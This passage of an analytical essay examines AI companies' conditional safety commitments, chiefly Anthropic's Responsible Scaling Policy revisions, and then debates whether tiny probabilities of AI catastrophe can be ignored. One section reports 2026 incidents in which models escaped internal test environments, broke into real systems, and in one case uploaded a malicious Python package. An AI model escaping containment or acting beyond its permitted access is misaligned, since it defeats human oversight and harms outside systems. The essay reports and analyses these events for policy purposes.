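A conditional commitment is a promise to adopt a safeguard once a stated warning sign or capability appears. It is a sensible answer to someone who thinks the current risk is low, because if they are right, the safeguard costs nothing yet. But the company has to keep the promise when the sign or capability appears. In the example, if the warning has a 50% chance of arriving in time and the company has a 50% chance of acting on it, the effective *w* is 25%, and paying 15 now is better after all.

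Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known attempt. The first version, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

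The promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed this when another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also changed a threshold in that version. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own would no longer automatically trigger stronger protections. It would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that these abilities did not need the stronger protections at the original threshold. That may be correct, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had changed the threshold because it was inconvenient.

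Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause, with exceptions | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the industry |
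| Reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close. In the second, every rival with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic will delay until it can make an equally strong case. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if rivals did not follow, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

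### Was Anthropic right to change its promise?

Anthropic's main reason is that its own restraint might not make the world safer. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument resembles the game in which two companies each gain by letting the other pay for safety. A promise to buy if the other does can solve that game, because the second company then gains 4 by buying and nothing by refusing. However, each company must be able to check what the other has done. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals depends on strong evidence about all rivals with such models, so one secretive company would be enough to prevent the promise from applying.

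Another reason is that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold when crossing it triggers a costly safeguard or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this problem in its old policy. Removing the required safeguard or pause weakens that incentive, but having outsiders judge whether the threshold has been crossed would address the same problem without giving up the safeguard.

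Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Critics reply that Anthropic's staff encouraged that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. According to Habryka, some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the company's models from state-backed hackers.

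Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the policy change before it had to break its word, but that it had still broken promises that other people relied on. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it, but he also wants the company held to account for abandoning it.

Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but became more favourable. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. This is a good suggestion because a fixed budget is easy to verify and does not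 depend on agreement that a threshold has been crossed.

The critics have strong evidence about past assurances, and it matters even if the new policy is better. A manager who defends low spending by pointing to a future promise should give that promise less weight, to account for the chance that competition will make it too expensive to keep.

### Safeguards that take years

Protecting model weights is the clearest case where waiting for a warning may fail. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for them. Level 4 is meant to resist theft by states, and version 3.0 recommends that the industry adopt roughly this level for models that could help experts create new biological weapons or that dramatically speed up research. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's view that no one can currently achieve level 5, the highest.

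A safeguard that nobody can yet build is likely to take years, because a company would first have to do the research and then redesign its hardware and working practices. The policy commits Anthropic to ambitious security research once its models reach the threshold for automated research. By the reasoning above, the research should start well before that threshold, because it is the cheap step and doing it early shortens the later wait.

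Even a safeguard made mostly of software can take months. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, over seven months later and nearly three months ahead of its target. The goal was not binding, so this is some evidence that a company can keep to a plan without a threat of pausing.

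A company also loses time if it does not notice a warning right away. Anthropic found one of the intrusions its models made into real computer systems about seven months after it happened. If a safeguard then takes another seven months to build, it will be ready in time only if the warning comes more than a year before the harm.

### Have warnings led to action?

The events of 2026 provide a partial test. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments over the summer, and that some broke into real systems. Gangwar (2026) adds in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python packages.

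On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. The company may extend the delay if progress is too slow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic took these costly steps within months of the incidents.

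It is less clear that the incidents caused them. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, but notes that the incidents had increased the pressure on the industry. Anthropic also did not present the delay as the result of crossing a threshold. It chose to delay, and version 3.1 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) had stated that it remained free to make such choices.

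The cost to shareholders is also uncertain, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, but a six-week pause is a weak test of that.

In a separate decision, Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable ones. This looks more like a conditional commitment, since release depended on adequate safeguards. It also shows the problem of lead times, because the models were ready before the filters were.

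Anthropic does much less on its own than it wants the law to require. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects stopping AI development altogether, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not name a test result or event that would change his mind.

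He wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without corresponding safety improvements. That would make the original 2023 promise a rule for everyone and remove the fear of losing to a less careful rival. Somebody would still have to judge when a model had crossed a threshold, and legislators would have to pass the law before the first dangerous model crossed one.

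## Can a probability be small enough to ignore?

Every calculation so far has multiplied the probability of a loss by its size, however small the probability. Some philosophers argue that people should treat any probability below a certain threshold as zero. If they are right, and the probability of an AI disaster is below that threshold, the argument from low probability succeeds whatever the size of the loss.

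### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment called "Pascal's mugging" in 2009, based on informal discussions among Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he gives the promise even a 1 in a trillion chance of being true, the offer is worth a million happy days on average. If he lowers his estimate, the stranger can promise more. Someone who maximises expected value, and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be, has to pay.

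Pascal cannot easily dismiss the stranger's promise by giving it a probability of exactly zero. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, he would then have to stay at zero even if the stranger took him to another dimension and showed him the magic. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest that he may discount the promise if there are many other equally unlikely possibilities, such as another stranger rewarding him for refusing. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, doubts a similar reply about infinite rewards, because it would be suspiciously convenient if the possibilities cancelled out exactly in every case.

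The view that Pascal should pay is called fanaticism. It holds that any chance of a large enough prize, however tiny, is better than a certain but modest benefit. Harris gives a less magical example in *Summary*. A donor can spend £1,500 on mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or on a project to simulate brains that is probably physically impossible but would have enormous value if it worked.

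### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Rejecting fanaticism also has a drawback. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then that one for 100 years at 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like a bargain. After 50,000 swaps she has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and she dies that night.

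Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** She accepts every swap and gives up a certain year for almost certain death. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** She refuses some swap, although it would multiply her reward enormously for a tiny extra risk.
- **Intransitivity.** She thinks each ticket better than the one before, but the last worse than the first. She would then pay to swap the last ticket for the first, and the devil could start again.

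Timidity has odd consequences even when no probability is small. One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on the value of a life. Suppose 10 billion happy years come very close to that limit, and you have to choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid person may refuse the second gamble because of the extra second of misery.

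Recklessness, the willingness to trade any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize, leads to trouble when a prize could be infinite. A reckless person should want the same tiny chance of an infinite prize even more, and so would give up every ordinary good for any chance of eternal life, however small.

### The thresholds people have proposed

Ignoring small probabilities is one way to be timid. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714, and others have since tried to say how small is small enough. Kosonen gives three figures and the reasons behind them:

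| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 die within a day, which keeps nobody awake |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row, which he treats as zero |

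Buffon and Condorcet wrote about ignoring small probabilities in the eighteenth century. Bradley Monton, a present-day philosopher who defends the practice, thinks people may choose their own threshold within reason. Nicholas Smith, another defender, holds that rationality permits people to ignore tiny probabilities but does not require it. Kosonen also doubts that everyone must use the same threshold.

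Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that always maximising expected utility can needlessly give people a high probability of ending up "poor and on death's door". This is a good reply to the common defence of expected value that the average result of many gambles approaches it in the long run. Someone who took a 1 in 2 quadrillion gamble every second would wait about 63 million years, on average, to win once.

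*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) goes further and treats the whole theory as something people can set aside when huge values break it. This would let Pascal keep his ten livres, but it gives an organisation no way to tell a mugging from a serious warning.

### Splitting one risk, adding up many

A threshold is useless without a rule for what counts as one risk, because a risk above the threshold can be divided into pieces below it, and someone who ignored every piece would ignore the whole risk. If the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is spread evenly over 75 years, the chance in any particular year is 1 in 2,500, which is above Buffon's threshold. The chance in any particular month is 1 in 30,000, which is below it. The chance on any particular day is about 1 in 900,000, which is below Condorcet's threshold too. Dividing the risk by the second in which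 the disaster starts and by which of 30,000 towns it starts in gives each piece a probability of about 1 in 2.4 quadrillion, which is below Monton's threshold.

Buffon's own example shows why a small probability can't always be ignored. A daily risk of death of 1 in 10,000 comes to about 3.6% over a year, so a man who ignores the risk on a given day may still sensibly buy life insurance.

Separate risks add up in the same way. Suppose a company makes one decision a day for ten years, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each risk is small enough to ignore under Buffon's test, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 17%. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities would allow people to take an arbitrarily high risk for an arbitrarily small reward. Smith and Monton reply that a person should judge similar choices together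 and stop ignoring the risk once their combined risk exceeds the threshold.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that this kind of solution is impractical. A regulator judging a new chemical would have to add its risk to those of all the other chemicals people will be exposed to, now and in the future. If the regulator considers each risk separately, the ignored risks can together make it nearly certain that somebody dies. If it considers all the risks together, the threshold no longer saves any work.

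Their other objection concerns two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a minute risk of cancer. Someone who treats that risk as zero must be indifferent between them, although the safer paint is plainly better. Using ignored risks to break ties fixes this case. But if the safer paint costs a penny more, there is no tie, and the rule favours the riskier paint however many children use the playground. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to avoid such difficulties by defining risk without using probability. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* replies that the paint problem remains.

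Any exact cut-off is also arbitrary. Lundgren and Stefánsson quote the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is larger by a thousandth of a percent. Peterson answered that the boundary is vague, like that of "tall". This makes the rule less arbitrary near the cut-off but does not solve the splitting problem.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. It ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it ignores the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 10,000, and the best outcomes up to the same total. Splitting an outcome into smaller pieces does not change its place in the ranking, so dividing a risk by day or by town no longer makes it small enough to ignore.

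Kosonen points out that this version may not ignore extinction even when extinction is very unlikely. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a future with enough suffering to be worse than extinction, then extinction is not among the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than extinction would ignore extinction, but only if its total probability were below the threshold.

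### Is fanaticism the lesser evil?

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the fanatical conclusion because he thinks the alternatives are worse. People who reject it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their choices. Those choices must also depend on distant events they cannot affect, including some in ancient Egypt.

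The Egyptian problem is easiest to see if value has an upper limit. If enough good things have already happened, the world is close to that limit and helping people today adds almost nothing. Someone deciding whether to relieve poverty would therefore first have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

One reply is that fanatics have this problem too. Kosonen cites a proof by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell that, given modest assumptions, nobody can both always disregard distant events and always prefer a gamble that gives at least as good a chance of every level of benefit. The conflict arises in gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, so Wilkinson's objection keeps some force in simpler cases, but it no longer clearly favors fanaticism.

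Wilkinson also argues that when many people take long shots, some will eventually succeed. Kosonen answers that this holds only if their chances are sufficiently independent. If a billion people pay the same mugger because he claims to have magic powers, either all of them are right about him or none are. Separate research projects are more like different lottery tickets, though they can also share a mistaken assumption.

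I see no agreed winner in this debate, and a spending decision does not need one unless the probability is very small indeed.

### Why regulators ignore some risks

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which a risk is treated as zero. In regulation, the usual example is a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. Fiksel explains in *De Minimis Risk* that American statutes often set absolute requirements that nobody can realistically meet. The Delaney Clause, for instance, bars food additives and colourings that cause cancer, however small the risk. In 1987 a federal appeals court refused to let regulators make an exception even for a dye with an estimated lifetime risk of 1 in 19 billion.

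The best justification for a threshold is that investigating a risk costs money. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1 in a million risk is worth $10 to each person exposed. That comes to $10,000 for a factory that exposes 1,000 people, which may be less than a study costs, and $3.3 billion for a product that exposes all 330 million Americans. The threshold is therefore a shortcut for a cost-benefit analysis, and it gives the wrong answer when many people are exposed or the remedy is cheap.

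Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that the de minimis principle is useful even as a shortcut, because many small risks can add up to a large one. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) reports that the risk researchers Aven and Seif disagree and call the principle "meaningful and useful" in practice. Both sides could accept a threshold for deciding which risks to study first, provided that someone occasionally checks the combined risk.

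People outside government do not consistently ignore such risks either. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely prevent or insure against dangers of about 1 in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, so the habit does not show that large sacrifices are justified at those odds. This is correct and follows from the cost-benefit test.

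### Do the AI forecasts fall below the thresholds?

The forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 exceed all three thresholds, so someone who accepts any of the thresholds would still have to count the risk. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold and about 550 times Condorcet's. The experts' 3% is 300 times Buffon's.

For shorter periods, the answer depends on which forecast and threshold are used. The superforecasters' forecast of 1 in a million by 2030 is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but 2 billion times Monton's. The experts' forecast of 1 in 5,000 is above all three. A company that looked only as far as 2030 and trusted the superforecasters could therefore use Buffon's threshold to justify ignoring the risk, but it would be splitting a larger risk into short periods and ignoring the first.

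Narayanan and Kapoor compare some reasoning about AI with Pascal's wager. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to arguments that give extinction an unfathomably large negative value and so make preventing it everyone's top priority all the time. But they accept that a well-founded 1% risk to billions of lives would call for drastic action, so they object to the evidence for such a figure rather than its size.

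### The chance of making the difference

A critic can accept that AI catastrophe is fairly likely and still argue that one organisation's money almost certainly won't prevent it. This is a better objection, because the money buys only a reduction in the risk. In the running example, the $20 million programme lowers a 1 in 1,000 risk by a tenth, so its chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, which is Buffon's threshold.

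For a small donor the chance is far smaller. Kosonen uses deliberately cautious figures, a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century and $1 billion of safety work that removes 1% of it. If smaller sums work in proportion, they imply the following:

| Spending on AI safety | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $20 million | 1 in 5 million |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

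All three probabilities are below Buffon's threshold and above Monton's. Replacing the 0.1% with the 5% median from an earlier survey of AI researchers raises the chance for $1 billion to 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

The familiar problem with ignoring these chances is that many of them together can make success almost certain. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and 100,000 defence stations can each fire at it, with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If all of them fire, the chance of stopping it is over 99%. But if each operator follows Buffon and ignores the chance of making a difference, nobody fires and everybody dies. Voting has the same structure, since one vote almost never decides an election.

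To avoid this, each operator has to consider what the whole group can achieve. Kosonen argues that this leaves the critic with no good option. If people should consider the group, then a donor should consider the chance that all spending on AI safety together succeeds, which may well be too large to ignore. If they should not, the threshold is a bad rule because it leads to avoidable disasters. The argument is persuasive, but it leaves open who belongs to the group, which might include future generations and the staff of rival companies.

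Comparing each option with doing nothing can also produce plain mistakes. Kosonen imagines two space programmes that might extend humanity's life beyond the billion years it has left on Earth:

| | Chance of 2 billion years | Chance of 5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 3% | 2% |
| Programme 2 | 4% | 1% |

The programmes cost the same and do equally well except in one case, which has a 1% chance. In that case, programme 1 gives 5 billion years and programme 2 gives 2 billion, so programme 1 is better. But someone who ignores any chance of 2% or less looks only at the middle column and picks programme 2.

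A finance department could misuse the rule even more easily. It could divide the $20 million programme into ten $2 million parts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the disaster, and reject them one at a time. The company would save $20 million and give up an expected $50 million.

The objection has some merit because, when the estimated benefit is 1 in 10 billion, an unmeasured harm could easily outweigh it. For instance, a grant might train researchers who later make AI more dangerous. That is a reason to check whether the programme helps at all, and to prefer work whose effects someone can test. The concern applies less to a company securing its own models, since it can test those protections.

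### Counting future generations

Tiny chances matter much more if future people count too. Kosonen compares a $10,000 donation to AI safety with one to malaria nets, which would save about 2.5 lives. If the AI safety donation cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, it saves 0.8 of a life, on average, among the 8 billion people now alive, which is fewer than the nets save. But if humanity would otherwise last another 87,000 years, with 11 billion people at a time living 80 years each, about 12 trillion people would still be born. Counting them, the same donation is worth about 1,200 lives.

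Some estimates of the number of future lives are far larger. Kosonen cites one of 10²⁴, from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. At that size, even a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 lives in expectation, and the reasoning starts to look like the mugger's. Tarsney (2023) finds that the case for putting the far future first looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, provided they "don't mind premising" their choices on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

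The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the valuation itself. Extinction prevented this century may still happen in the next, so the size of the future depends on later risks as well. As Kosonen sets out his simplest model, each century of human existence has a value *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The value of a cut in this century's risk then follows in three steps:

1. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/*r* centuries of existence, counting this one. Survival is therefore worth *v*/*r*.
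2. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*.
3. The gain is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which equals *f* × *v*.

The risk cancels out, so even removing *all* of this century's risk is worth only one century of human existence, or about 14 billion lives with the population above. That is a lot, but not astronomical, and a small enough *f* makes it negligible. In this model, contrary to what pessimists about AI often assume, a higher risk does not make safety work more valuable, because a more dangerous world also has a shorter future to save.

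The result changes if the danger is temporary. Some writers believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. The same model gives these values for lowering this century's risk by one percentage point:

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Value in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.4 billion |
| 1% | 1% | 14 billion |
| 10% | 0.1% | 140 billion |

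Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, replies that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average, so the hypothesis need not be probable. In the table, giving the bottom row a 1% chance and the top row 99% roughly doubles the value, from 1.4 to 2.7 billion lives. If the later risk were 1 in 10 million per century instead of 0.1%, the same 1% chance would account for almost the entire value.

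The 1% estimate is above every threshold for ignoring small probabilities, so the dispute is over whether the estimate is justified. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objects to giving "nontrivial" probabilities to implausible claims without substantial new evidence. He is right that even a probability described as small needs support.

His challenge also weakens the case for safety spending by less than it may seem. With a constant 10% risk per century, the $10,000 donation is worth about 14 lives instead of 1,200, which is still more than the nets would save. The comparison depends on Kosonen's guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. If it removed a tenth as much, the donation would save 1.4 lives, fewer than the nets would.

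Governments can avoid much of this argument by counting only the benefits to people already alive, as Shulman and Thornley mostly do. They make an exception for projects that would do little for the present generation, mainly refuges to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. They want governments to spend on these only as much as present citizens are willing to pay.
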